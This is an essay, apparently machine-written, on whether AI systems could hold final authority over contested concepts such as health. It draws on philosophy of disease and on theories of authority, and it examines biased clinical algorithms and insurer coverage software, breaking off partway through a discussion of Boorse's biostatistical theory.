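# Whether AI systems can have the final say on contested concepts such as health

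## Why the definition of health is disputed

Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could have the final say on what counts as healthy depends on both what it can do and what kind of concept health is. One view is that no AI system should have the final say, because defining health requires ethical judgement and an ability to deliberate that current systems lack.

Doctors and philosophers were arguing about the concept of health long before AI systems existed. Some take health to be the absence of disease. The 1948 constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) sets a higher standard, defining health as complete well-being in body, mind and social life, so that being free of disease is not enough. The choice of definition has practical consequences. *What Is a Disease for Doctors?* (Consorti, Melcarne and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Germund Hesslow, who listed four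 uses for a definition of disease: to start an investigation or treatment, to secure welfare, to excuse someone from work and, in mental illness, to lift moral and legal responsibility.

### A thick concept and a contested one

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. The label comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Cruel and selfish are thick, while good and bad are thin because they evaluate but describe very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that a selfish act is bad in some way, but a bad act is selfish only if the person puts herself ahead of others. Williams described thick concepts as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding".

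Health is a thick concept, because calling someone healthy both describes her body or mind and evaluates its condition as good. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023), a paper on the values in AI benchmarks, gives health as an example of a thick concept and uses the WHO's definition to illustrate it.

Philosophers disagree about how closely the descriptive and evaluative parts of a word's meaning are connected. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by showing lack of respect must also grant that it is rude, so a criticism follows from plain facts. Her critics point to words whose values they reject. For example, a person can agree that something is an overt sexual display and still decline to condemn it as lewd. The same objection seems to apply to medical words. A psychiatrist in 1960 and one today could agree on every fact about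 a gay man's body and conduct and disagree about whether he was ill.

Gallie (1956) examines this kind of disagreement in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. He imagines a sport with no points, no judges and no end to the season. One team bowls fast, another bowls straight, and each team's supporters call it the champions because they believe it plays the game best. Everyone may agree which team has the most supporters, but the other teams' supporters don't accept that this makes it the champions. Gallie thought that some real disputes are similar, in that no argument resolves them, yet respectable arguments and evidence keep them going.

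Gallie's examples of essentially contested concepts are art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life, but health meets most of the same conditions. The concept has to credit someone with a valued achievement. Many people are born healthy, so "achievement" is an awkward word here, but "healthy" is plainly a term of approval. The thing valued must also have several parts that people can rank differently. *Health Concepts in Medicine and the Role of Philosophy* (Lalumera, 2025) reports four families of definition in the medical literature: health as no disease, as well-being, as capacity or functioning, and as adaptation or resilience. An eighty-year-old with well-controlled diabetes who runs her own household is healthy under some of these definitions but not others. The concept must also be open to changes that nobody can predict, such as medicine's newer habit of counting raised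 risk as a disease even without symptoms. Finally, people who use the concept must know that they are using it against rivals, as the WHO did when it defined health as "not merely the absence of disease" in reply to the view that health is no more than that.

Gallie's two further conditions fit health less well. He added them to distinguish real disputes from confusions in which people use one word for two things. All the parties must trace the concept back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain what the exemplar achieved. Health has no such exemplar, only a set of agreed cases, such as a broken leg or an infected wound. It would also be hard to show that a century of argument has made anyone healthier. Gallie had similar trouble with art and democracy and still counted them as essentially contested. However, the poor fit leaves open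 the possibility that "health" covers several concepts that careful analysis could separate.

Competent people disagree about how to use the word "health", and more facts alone do not settle the disagreement. Consorti and colleagues gave written cases to nineteen Italian doctors and senior medical students and asked whether each was a disease. One case was a woman with a precancerous change in the cervix. One respondent called it a disease because it might degenerate, while another said it was not a disease, because it might regress or stay as it was. One respondent also gave answers that were hard to reconcile, counting the cervical lesion as a disease because doctors could treat it, but counting as healthy a woman who had undergone surgery because of an inherited mutation that raises the risk of cancer. The researchers chose this small group for its variety, so the proportions who gave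 each answer mean little. But the study does show that people with the same facts can reach opposite conclusions, and an earlier survey of 223 Norwegian physicians also found wide variation.

### Three kinds of theory

Naturalism about health is the view that biological facts alone settle what is healthy or diseased. Its best-known defender, Christopher Boorse, defines disease as functioning below the level typical of the species. Naturalists can point to how doctors diagnose disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* gives the example of mesenteric adenitis. A physician who diagnoses it relies not only on fever and a sore abdomen but also on the fact that lymph nodes in a particular place are inflamed and failing to do their normal job. Naturalism also explains how a whole society can be wrong about a disease, because a society can be wrong about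 biology. But it is hard to separate normal from abnormal function, because bodies vary and some conditions have no clear break in the underlying mechanism between the sick and the well.

Normativism about health is the view that calling a state healthy or diseased always involves a value judgement. Its stronger versions, often called constructivism, reverse the naturalist's order. They hold that people first dislike a condition, then look for a bodily process behind it, and then call that process abnormal. There is some historical support for this view. In the nineteenth century, the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves who tried to escape had a disease, which he called "drapetomania". But normativists need to explain what makes a judgement medical, since most people think it a misfortune to be poor or to have no sense of humour, yet don't treat either as a medical problem.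 John Harris has proposed counting as a disorder any harmful condition that emergency-room staff would be negligent not to remedy if they could. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this test, taken literally, would require staff to teach immigrants the local language. Shane Glackin replies that treating some conditions as medical is the morally right thing to do, and that a normativist need say no more.

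Jerome Wakefield's harmful dysfunction analysis, which he published in 1992 for mental disorder and others have extended to disease in general, requires both dysfunction and harm. Taylor (2026) explains in *Is the Disease Concept Enough?* that, on this analysis, some part of the body or mind must fail to perform the function for which natural selection favoured it, and the failure must be harmful by the standards of the person's culture. This excludes a single dead cell, which is a dysfunction but harms nobody, and poverty, which is harmful but involves no failed mechanism. The analysis has trouble with conditions such as depression, because some cases may be a working low-mood system responding to bad circumstances. If so, those cases involve no dysfunction, and people who plainly benefit from treatment have no medical label with which to claim it. Wakefield's analysis is only one way to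 combine naturalist and normativist ideas. Thorell (2023) argues in *Health and Disease* that theories may lie at various points between the two poles.

### Homosexuality, hysteria and obesity

Until the 1970s, American psychiatrists listed homosexuality as a disorder in their profession's standard catalogue, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Activists argued that the diagnosis was a moral judgment presented as a medical one, and their lobbying, rather than any new discovery, led to the change. Normativists conclude that psychiatrists listed homosexuality because of their values and removed it because their values improved. Naturalists reply that homosexuality was never a disease because it never involved a malfunction, and that the activists showed psychiatrists they were breaking their own rules.

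A naturalist account needs a theory of function that implies homosexuality was not a disorder, even in 1960. A theory that defines function by contribution to survival and reproduction does not obviously imply this. Wakefield's harm condition is little help, because it depends on the standards of the person's culture, and much of American culture in 1960 regarded homosexuality as a harm. A naturalist who uses his account would therefore have to show that no naturally selected mechanism has failed.

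Physicians in antiquity considered hysteria a bodily disease of women, nineteenth-century physicians diagnosed it widely, and American psychiatrists kept "hysterical neurosis" in the DSM until 1980. A normativist would say that the diagnosis reflected Victorian ideas of how women should behave, and a naturalist would say that nobody ever found the malfunction. Both can be right, yet many patients had real symptoms, including fits and paralysis, which doctors went on treating under other names. Wakefield's analysis, which requires both harm and dysfunction, handles this case fairly well. There was harm, but no one dysfunction was common to all the cases, so hysteria was not a single disease, though it may have been several.

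Defenders of the rival theories now mostly agree in their verdicts on homosexuality and hysteria, but explain them differently. Obesity is harder because they share no verdict on it. Constructivists say that researchers looked for links with blood pressure and life expectancy because people already found fatness disgusting. A naturalist can answer that the links exist whatever the motive for looking. But a link with later illness is not itself a malfunction, and Taylor includes obesity among the conditions that may be functional adaptations of the body to its environment. If so, naturalism and Wakefield's hybrid theory would not count obesity as a disease, however great the risk, and this would disadvantage patients who want an insurer to pay for treatment. Normativists can call obesity a disease, but they then have to defend the values behind that label to people who find it insulting. Further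 research on metabolism could settle whether obesity involves a dysfunction, but not whether the label of disease should depend on dysfunction.

### Choosing a concept for a purpose

Questions of that second sort have led some philosophers to ask which concept of disease people should use, given what they want it for, instead of what disease really is. This approach is known as conceptual engineering. Lalumera describes three stages: working out what the concept has to do, designing one that does it, and putting it into use. Astronomers did something similar when they redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto. Lalumera says the DSM's revision committee did too, when it changed its definition of mental disorder so that homosexuality fell outside it. A counterexample can refute a traditional definition, but a proposal cannot be false, so critics can only give reasons for not adopting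 it.

Medicine serves several purposes. An economist comparing two vaccination campaigns needs a definition of health that she can measure across a population. Researchers testing a cancer drug may want to know how patients' lives go as well as whether tumours shrink. In 2011 Machteld Huber and colleagues proposed defining health as the ability to adapt and to manage oneself, which allows a very old person with several illnesses to count as healthy. A definition that suits one purpose may be useless for another. Lalumera therefore adds the task of "conceptual choice", in which someone has to rank the purposes and ask whether the people campaigning for them are entitled to do so.

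In 2014, Quill Kukla proposed a concept of health intended to guide just health institutions. For Kukla, a state is a health condition if medicalising it would be best for collective well-being, given a society's resources and situation. Medicalising a state means giving health professionals and institutions a substantial part in understanding, identifying or managing it. This definition is entirely normative, but people can still misapply it. For example, medicalising a slave's wish to escape was never best for collective well-being, even if Cartwright's readers believed it was. Taylor counts this possibility of error as an advantage over the simpler idea that a disease is whatever doctors treat as one.

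Veit (2025), in *Why the concepts of health and disease cannot be grounded in social justice alone*, objects that a purely normative project of this kind is self-defeating. Bad housing and poor schools also make people's lives worse, so if justice is the only test, nothing distinguishes health conditions from other moral concerns, or medicine from other institutions that pursue justice. Kukla can partly answer this objection, because the definition depends specifically on whether medical institutions should be involved. But that answer requires a prior idea of what makes an institution medical, which is what the normativist had difficulty explaining.

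Taylor tries to keep what is useful on both sides by using two labels. "Disease" would mean a biological dysfunction that is best medicalised, and "health condition" would mean any bodily state that is best medicalised. Pregnancy is then a health condition but not a disease, whereas Kukla's rough definition of disease includes it. The distinction could matter to patients with addictions, because the disease label often leads them to see themselves as broken and unable to control their choices, while the best treatments depend on their using the control they have. The old dispute remains, however, because a patient and an insurer may well interpret "best medicalised" differently.

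### Where to draw the line

Doctors seldom consult a theory of health at work. They use a working definition, which is a measurable rule, threshold or label that stands in for the concept. Blood pressure, for example, varies continuously, so any line between normal and high separates people whose readings are nearly the same. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the line from 140/90 to 130/80 millimetres of mercury. The measured prevalence of high blood pressure among American adults rose from roughly 32% to roughly 46% because the definition had changed, not because anyone's health had. Researchers can measure the risk of heart attack and stroke at a given pressure, but that evidence doesn't settle whether the risk warrants diagnosing tens of millions more people.

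A recent proposal would instead narrow the definition of a disease. Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia is a cancer of the white blood cells that usually progresses slowly. The current criteria require more than 5 billion B cells of a single clone per litre of blood. People with fewer such cells and no other sign of the disease are diagnosed with monoclonal B-cell lymphocytosis, a less frightening name. In *De‐diagnosing chronic lymphocytic leukaemia*, Johnstone, Allen and colleagues (2025) propose raising the threshold to 10 billion and removing the leukaemia label from some people already diagnosed.

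Their case is partly statistical. About 80% of patients are at an early, low-risk stage when they are diagnosed, there is no evidence that treating them before symptoms appear helps, and the higher threshold predicts survival better than the present one. The rest of the case concerns how the word "leukaemia" affects people. Peter Allen, who co-wrote the paper, was thirty when a routine workplace check in 2001 led to his diagnosis. He has never had symptoms or needed treatment. But he found travel and life insurance almost impossible to get, stopped telling prospective employers about his condition, and by 2006 was suffering from anxiety and depression. His lymphocyte count at the time was 8 billion per litre, below the threshold he and his co-authors now propose.

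One man's history cannot show how common such harm is, but Johnstone and colleagues also cite studies in which patients under surveillance report high anxiety and a quality of life that does not recover with time. They considered a more radical rule, reserving the word "leukaemia" for people who need treatment, but rejected it because those who are very likely to need treatment later can use the warning to prepare. Blood counts cannot determine how to weigh that warning against years of distress in people like Allen, and the researchers want patients and ethicists, as well as haematologists, to help decide.

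## What it means to have the final say over a definition

Even if a higher threshold for leukaemia predicts survival better, that alone does not oblige any laboratory to use it, or any insurer to treat a man like Peter Allen as free of the disease. An organisation has to adopt the threshold, and other people have to follow it. Anyone who offers a definition of health, human or machine, therefore needs both enough knowledge for others to believe them and some right to be followed.

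### Knowing better and being in charge

Philosophers distinguish theoretical from practical authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that a theoretical authority's judgement is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority's directive is a reason to do something. A doctor who diagnoses anaemia gives her patient a reason to believe he has it. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a reason to keep to it, even if they think 60 would be safe. Most theorists hold that a legitimate directive is a "content-independent" reason, meaning its force comes from who issued it and not from what it requires.

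Definitions blur this distinction because they look like statements of fact but also direct what people do. "Leukaemia starts at 5 billion cells" sounds like a finding, but a laboratory that follows it will print "leukaemia" on a patient's report, and an insurer who reads the report may refuse the patient a policy. A committee of experts can therefore move from one kind of authority to the other without anyone deciding that it should.

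The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how knowing better can give someone the right to direct others. According to his normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him by accepting the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly. These reasons must already apply to him, independently of the directives. Suppose a family doctor wants to prevent strokes without giving people needless pills. If she would do this better by following a blood-pressure guideline than by working out each case herself, the people who wrote the guideline have authority over her on that matter.

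Raz connects this thesis to two others. According to the dependence thesis, directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people they bind. According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces those reasons rather than merely adding to them. A doctor who treats the guideline as one more reason and then weighs everything again loses the benefit of following it.

The normal justification thesis does not require an authority to be human. If doctors would serve their own reasons better by following a program's classifications, the program would seem to pass Raz's test, but only for some people and some questions. A threshold for hypertension might bind a family doctor but not a specialist in the condition. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is government psychologists who could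 pick better friends for a man than he would pick himself. An old woman may likewise be entitled to decide whether her own life is healthy. Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, a condition Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

Contested concepts raise a deeper difficulty for Raz's test, which assumes some standard for complying better with one's reasons. Blood-pressure treatment has at least a partial standard, since everyone wants fewer strokes. But the dispute over the word "leukaemia" is partly about how much each reason should count, so people will also disagree about who handles the reasons better. The test cannot identify an authority on how much each reason should count until someone has answered that question. Raz also holds that the ability to secure coordination is a major source of legitimacy,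 which gives people a separate reason to accept a common definition. Hospitals that share a threshold can compare their patients even if the threshold is not the best one. This is a reason for some body to have authority over thresholds, but it does not show which body that should be.

Other critics think Raz's test is too easy to pass. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that it supplies reasons of the wrong kind. He gives the example of a financial adviser whose instructions would make a client richer. The client would be unwise to ignore them, but he is not accountable to the adviser if he does, and the adviser has no standing to demand that he obey. Raz replies that a person can have a duty to follow directives without owing that duty to whoever issued them. In Thomas Christiano's example, George, who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run one of their weapons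 factories because he knows he will do it worse than anyone else they could hire. He serves his own reasons best by following their directives, yet it seems perverse to conclude that they have authority over him. N. P. Adams would repair the theory by requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people ought to do. An AI system could be very accurate and still fail the second condition.

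Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, rejects the inference from knowing better to having authority, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". He accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but replies to them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His first example is medicine, where people sensibly defer to a doctor's knowledge, but the doctor's right to operate on them comes mainly from their consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs another basis, and expertise cannot be that basis if reasonable people doubt who the experts are. Estlund compares this to religion, where one view may be true without giving its believers the right to rule over everyone who mistakenly doubts it. He does not count every doubt, and dismisses objections from people who want to subordinate another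 race. Even if a program classified health correctly, reasonable people who could not tell that it did would still doubt it.

In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund says he does not mean the question "What makes you boss?" rhetorically and that there can be legitimate bosses. His model is the jury. A jailer must not free a convict whom he privately believes to be innocent, and neighbours must not punish a defendant whom the jury acquitted, even if the jury was wrong. The verdict binds them partly because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation tend to produce correct verdicts, and partly because people with very different views can accept that they do. A coin toss would be just as fair to both sides, but nobody would think it could justify a prison sentence. On this account, a fallible AI system could make binding decisions, but only as part of a procedure with some tendency to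 get things right that reasonable people could recognise. Who counts as reasonable, and what part the public should have in the procedure, are separate questions.

### Meaning, threshold and case

"Defining health" can mean three tasks. The first is fixing what the concept means, as the WHO tried to do in 1948. The second is choosing a working definition, as American cardiologists did when they lowered the threshold for high blood pressure to 130/80. The third is applying a working definition to a case, as a nurse does when she reads a patient's blood pressure and writes "hypertensive" on the chart. Fixing the meaning requires people to rank the concept's purposes. Choosing a working definition requires that too, along with knowledge of what clinics can measure. Applying one may require only arithmetic, though borderline cases often require more.

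Most software in health care applies definitions rather than setting them, but choices made in building it can still determine what health means in practice. An engineer who needs something for a model to predict will pick a number that is already in the database, and that number becomes the working definition. If a hospital then uses no other measure, that number determines who counts as ill there, whatever the doctors believe "ill" means.

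A program can have more or less power over any of these tasks. It gives advice when it marks a patient's record and the doctor may ignore the mark. It makes a delegated decision when it enrols patients in a treatment programme by itself, under a rule that the hospital can rewrite or withdraw. It would have final authority only if no doctor, hospital, regulator or court could change the result. A hospital might choose a definition and delegate only its application. It might also delegate the choice without noticing, by buying software with a built-in definition and then letting doctors argue over individual patients.

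How final a decision is depends on who may overrule it, by what procedure, and how much time, money and knowledge that takes. A higher court may overrule a trial judge if the losing side appeals before the deadline and can pay a lawyer. A constitutional amendment can override even a supreme court's constitutional ruling, though legislators may need decades to pass one. An appeal that takes six months does little for someone who needs a nursing-home bed tonight, and people cannot appeal a decision they do not know about. Finality is therefore largely a matter of degree, and it is debatable whether a decision that people can revise later counts as final at all.

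The answers may also depend on whether one looks at the rules or at what people do. Political philosophers say that a state has authority in fact, or de facto, when people generally obey it because many of them think it has the right to rule. Whether it has authority by right is a separate question. Writers in other fields often call authority in fact "legitimate". For example, *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) discusses the legitimacy of "AI authorities", meaning a widespread belief that those in power are using that power rightfully. People could believe this about a hospital's software and be mistaken. Software can also have authority in fact without anyone believing it has a right to it, if staff follow its output out of habit or because they have no time to check it.

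### Cost as a measure of need

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so the hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. Researchers rarely see inside such software, but this team had its inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, along with the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015.

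The software used a year of insurance claims to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their own doctors, who decided whether they would benefit. The score was supposed to reflect the need for care, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

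The score was fair as a prediction of cost, but it understated how ill Black patients were. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse anaemia. The program did not use race as an input. The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs each year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they found it harder to get care or had less reason to trust the people offering it.

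To estimate how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. All three models performed reasonably well by the usual measures, and one could defend any of the three targets as a measure of who would benefit, so better statistics would not have settled which one to use.

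The manufacturer chose the definition. The choice was unremarkable, since the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading products, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, and one aim of the programmes was to avoid expensive hospital stays. The manufacturer and any buyer who asked what the score predicted could see the definition, but patients could not, and many would not have known they had a score. The manufacturer could change what the program predicted, the hospital could move the thresholds or stop using the product, and a doctor could recommend a patient whom the program had ranked too low.

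Formally, then, the score was never final, and for most patients it was only advice to a doctor. The study's enrolment figures partly reflect how doctors used that advice, though administrative rules also affected enrolment. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. A random draw of patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Doctors' freedom to depart from the score therefore corrected little of its bias, and nobody had asked them whether cost was the right thing to predict.

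After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, its staff repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. In an experiment, the two groups then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019, an improved product was planned but had not yet been released.

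Researchers have since treated the case as a general warning. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses it to study how the choice of inputs, as well as the choice of target, affects which patients a score selects. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost, because cost is easy to measure and predicts the use of care well. The mistake was to treat spending as need among people with unequal access to care. In January 2026 the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, asked for equity audits of such systems and for communities to have the power to veto them, according to Digital Health Insights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026). Unlike an audit, which changes only who can see a score, a veto would change who can overrule it.

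### The race term in the kidney equation

For years, a short formula that involved no AI determined which kidney patients could start waiting for a transplant. Doctors judge kidneys by their filtration rate, which they can measure most accurately by infusing a chemical into the blood and tracking how the body clears it. Laboratories usually estimate the rate instead, using the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The two standard American equations also included race, because Black participants in the original studies had higher measured filtration, on average, at the same creatinine level. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, the race term raised a Black patient's estimate by 21.2% in the older equation and 15.9% in the newer one.

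A higher estimate means healthier kidneys. Patients who are not yet on dialysis start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 millilitres a minute. Suppose a woman's estimate is 18 without the race term. Her waiting time starts if her record lists her as White, but if it lists her as Black, the newer equation multiplies 18 by 1.159, which gives about 20.9, too high for her waiting time to start. The race on her record may also depend on who filled it in. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes concerns about how clinics sorted people into races and what the race term meant for patients who identified as multiracial.

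Several American institutions began to reconsider the race term in 2019. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology then set up a task force, which met for ten months, compared 26 ways of estimating filtration and heard testimony from patients, clinicians and trainees. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the task force's six criteria. Some were largely technical, such as agreement with measured filtration and the availability of the test, but others, such as "patient centeredness" and the consequences for care, were not. In 2021 the task force recommended that every American laboratory immediately adopt a new equation, which researchers had refitted from scratch without race.

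The task force had theoretical authority. It could only make recommendations, which laboratories followed because they believed them or found it awkward not to. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for the national waiting list, had practical authority. Slides from SRTR, the registry that analyses American transplant data, give the dates of its rule changes. On 27 July 2022 the network prohibited transplant programmes from using any formula with a race term. On 5 January 2023 it began to restore lost waiting time to Black candidates whose records showed an estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or lower without the race term.

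The network made transplant programmes responsible for correcting the error. They had until January 2024 to notify every registered kidney candidate, check their entire lists and submit a request for each person who qualified (OPTN, 2025). Good Morning America reported that a woman named Evans received a letter moving the start of her waiting time from April 2019 to 2015. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received such corrections, according to a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues that HealthDay reported on in March 2026. The median gain was 1.7 years, according to epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026), and the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The researchers did not assign the policy at random, so other changes in those years may account for part of the increase.

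Researchers had chosen this working definition, and laboratories and transplant programmes had adopted it. Anyone could read it in a journal, so it was far more open than the commercial risk score, but that did little for a patient who saw one number on a laboratory report and did not know that her race had been used to calculate it. A laboratory could change the equation for its own reports, while only the network could change it for the whole waiting list. The equation was therefore not formally final, although changing it took about three years from the first institutions' doubts to the national ban. Restoring waiting time could not help patients who had already died.

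Removing race from a definition does not always correct it. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) describes a risk score for which family history was recorded less fully among Black participants. Black participants made up 74.4% of the higher-risk half with a race adjustment and 66.1% without one, so removing race would have missed some of the people most in need of screening. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reports that lung specialists endorsed race-neutral equations in 2023, while other groups urged caution.

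How much a definition matters also depends on what people use it for. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026) applied the new kidney equation to 21,617 people in Amsterdam. Estimates of kidney function fell for people of African descent, and slightly more of them met the definition of kidney disease, but the overall classification hardly changed. The same change mattered far more to Americans close to the transplant threshold, because a difference of two or three millilitres could add years to a person's wait.

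### Algorithms and medical necessity

American health insurers generally pay only for care that is medically necessary. "Medically necessary" is a thick term like "healthy", because it implies that a treatment is worth providing. Insurers turn it into written criteria, and some use software to help apply them.

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Both patients had belonged to its Medicare Advantage plans, through which private companies provide the government's insurance for older people. UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict, which predicts how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility by comparing her with earlier patients. The families allege that the company relied on these predictions to stop paying for care that doctors still considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide to planning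 care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

The complaint also alleges that patients who appealed got more than 90% of their denials reversed, but that only about 0.2% of members appealed. If those figures are right, denials can be close to final in practice even when most appeals succeed. To appeal, a family has to find out that it can, gather medical records and perhaps pay for the nursing home in the meantime. The figures do not show that nine in ten of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The families further allege that employees refused to show the program's reports to patients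 and doctors, saying they were proprietary. On the families' account, the company and its supplier chose the working definition, only they could see it, and patients could challenge its result but not the definition.

Having a doctor sign off at the end may not change much. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had signed off on denials in batches after software found a mismatch between a test and the diagnosis. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up payment for routine procedures. The doctors had the formal authority to make those decisions, but 1.2 seconds is too little time to deliberate about a patient.

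A California law that took effect in January 2025 regulates how insurers apply the concept of medical necessity to individual cases. Only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The federal rules for Medicare Advantage also restrict which definition insurers may use. Since 2024, insurers have had to follow Medicare's own coverage criteria, and they may add their own only where Medicare's are incomplete. They must publish these additional criteria and base them on current evidence. In June 2025, the Medicare agency announced a trial, to begin in six states in January 2026, in which companies would use AI to help review requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. Clinicians would still decide on denials, but the companies would earn a share of the money the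 reviews saved.

A separate 2024 federal rule deals with discrimination. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that it covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from software to a paper triage flowchart, so it could apply to both the kidney equation and the cost-based score. Fierce Healthcare adds that the rule also covers health insurers. A court later struck down its provisions on gender identity, but in June 2026 the federal health department announced that its core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026). The rule lets patients and regulators challenge a tool that discriminates, but it does not help a patient whose insurer applies the same strict definition of necessity to everyone.

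A doctor can sign a decision without having chosen the definition of health behind it. A doctor in California could read a patient's entire file, make the decision herself and still start from a predicted discharge date. To question the prediction, she would need to know which earlier patients it was based on, and whether they went home because they had recovered or because their insurers had stopped paying.

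## Whether data alone can define health

*Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) sets out the best-known naturalist theory of health, which depends on comparing each person with a group. If biological facts alone determine the right group, a computer with enough medical records might work out what health is without relying on anyone's values. Otherwise, somebody has to choose the group, however many records the computer has.

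### The biostatistical theory

Boorse started from the old medical axiom that health is the absence of disease, and looked for a definition of disease that would match the conditions medical textbooks list. He thought the usual suggestions failed, such as defining disease by what is undesirable or by what doctors treat. Diseases are mostly undesirable, but so is being short, which textbooks do not count as a disease. Cowpox is a disease, yet catching it could save someone's life in a smallpox epidemic. Doctors also prescribe contraceptives but do not consider fertility an illness.

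His alternative, the biostatistical theory, starts from function. Animals adjust their behaviour to reach certain goals, and the function of a body part is what it contributes to those goals. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping helps keep the animal alive, so pumping is its function. Boorse concedes that nature does not fix one final goal. Most of what an animal does helps it survive, helps its species survive and spreads its genes, all at once, so biologists choose which goal to study according to their interests. He settled on individual survival and reproduction because those are the goals he found in physiology textbooks. Whether a part contributes to a given goal is an empirical question.

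A part's normal contribution depends on whose body it is in. Being unable to walk means that something is wrong with an adult but not with a baby. Boorse therefore compares each person with a reference class, which he defines as "an age group of a sex of a species", such as girls aged seven to nine. He thought doctors might sometimes have to consider race too. A part's normal function is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in members of the reference class.

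On this theory, a person is healthy if every part of her body is ready to perform all its normal functions with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below that level. A haemophiliac who never cuts himself still has a disease, because his blood would not clot if he did. A long-distance runner's powerful heart is healthy, because it works better than is typical. "Typical" covers a central region of the range within the class, and Boorse wrote that the distance from the average to the edge of this region can "only be conventionally chosen". He did not think this mattered much, since most diseases reduce function a great deal.

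The theory explains why haemophilia is a disease, since human blood typically clots, and why the inability to regrow a lost leg is not, since human legs typically do not grow back. It works less well for conditions that nearly everyone has, such as lungs irritated by polluted air. Boorse tentatively proposed counting any limit on function that the environment causes as a disease, however common it is. *Learning from disability studies to introduce the role of the individual* quotes his 2014 restatement, which also replaced "disease" with "pathological condition" and required a part to contribute to survival or reproduction, where he had earlier written "and".

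Boorse calls the theory value-free in the sense that calling a condition a disease doesn't imply that anyone should treat it, and the fact that someone should treat a condition doesn't imply that it is a disease. He argues that people rely on values to decide what to do about a disease, but not to identify it.

### The same lungs in different groups

Whether a person counts as having a disease can depend on the comparison group. Suppose a person's lungs hold 3.0 litres, and adults in general average 4.0 litres with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5 litres. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives a score of (3.0 − 4.0) ÷ 0.5 = −2.0. If doctors draw the line for disease at −1.96, which cuts off the lowest 2.5% of a bell curve, the person has a disease. Compared with heavy smokers, who average 3.2 litres with the same standard deviation, the same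 lungs score (3.0 − 3.2) ÷ 0.5 = −0.4, which is well within the normal range.

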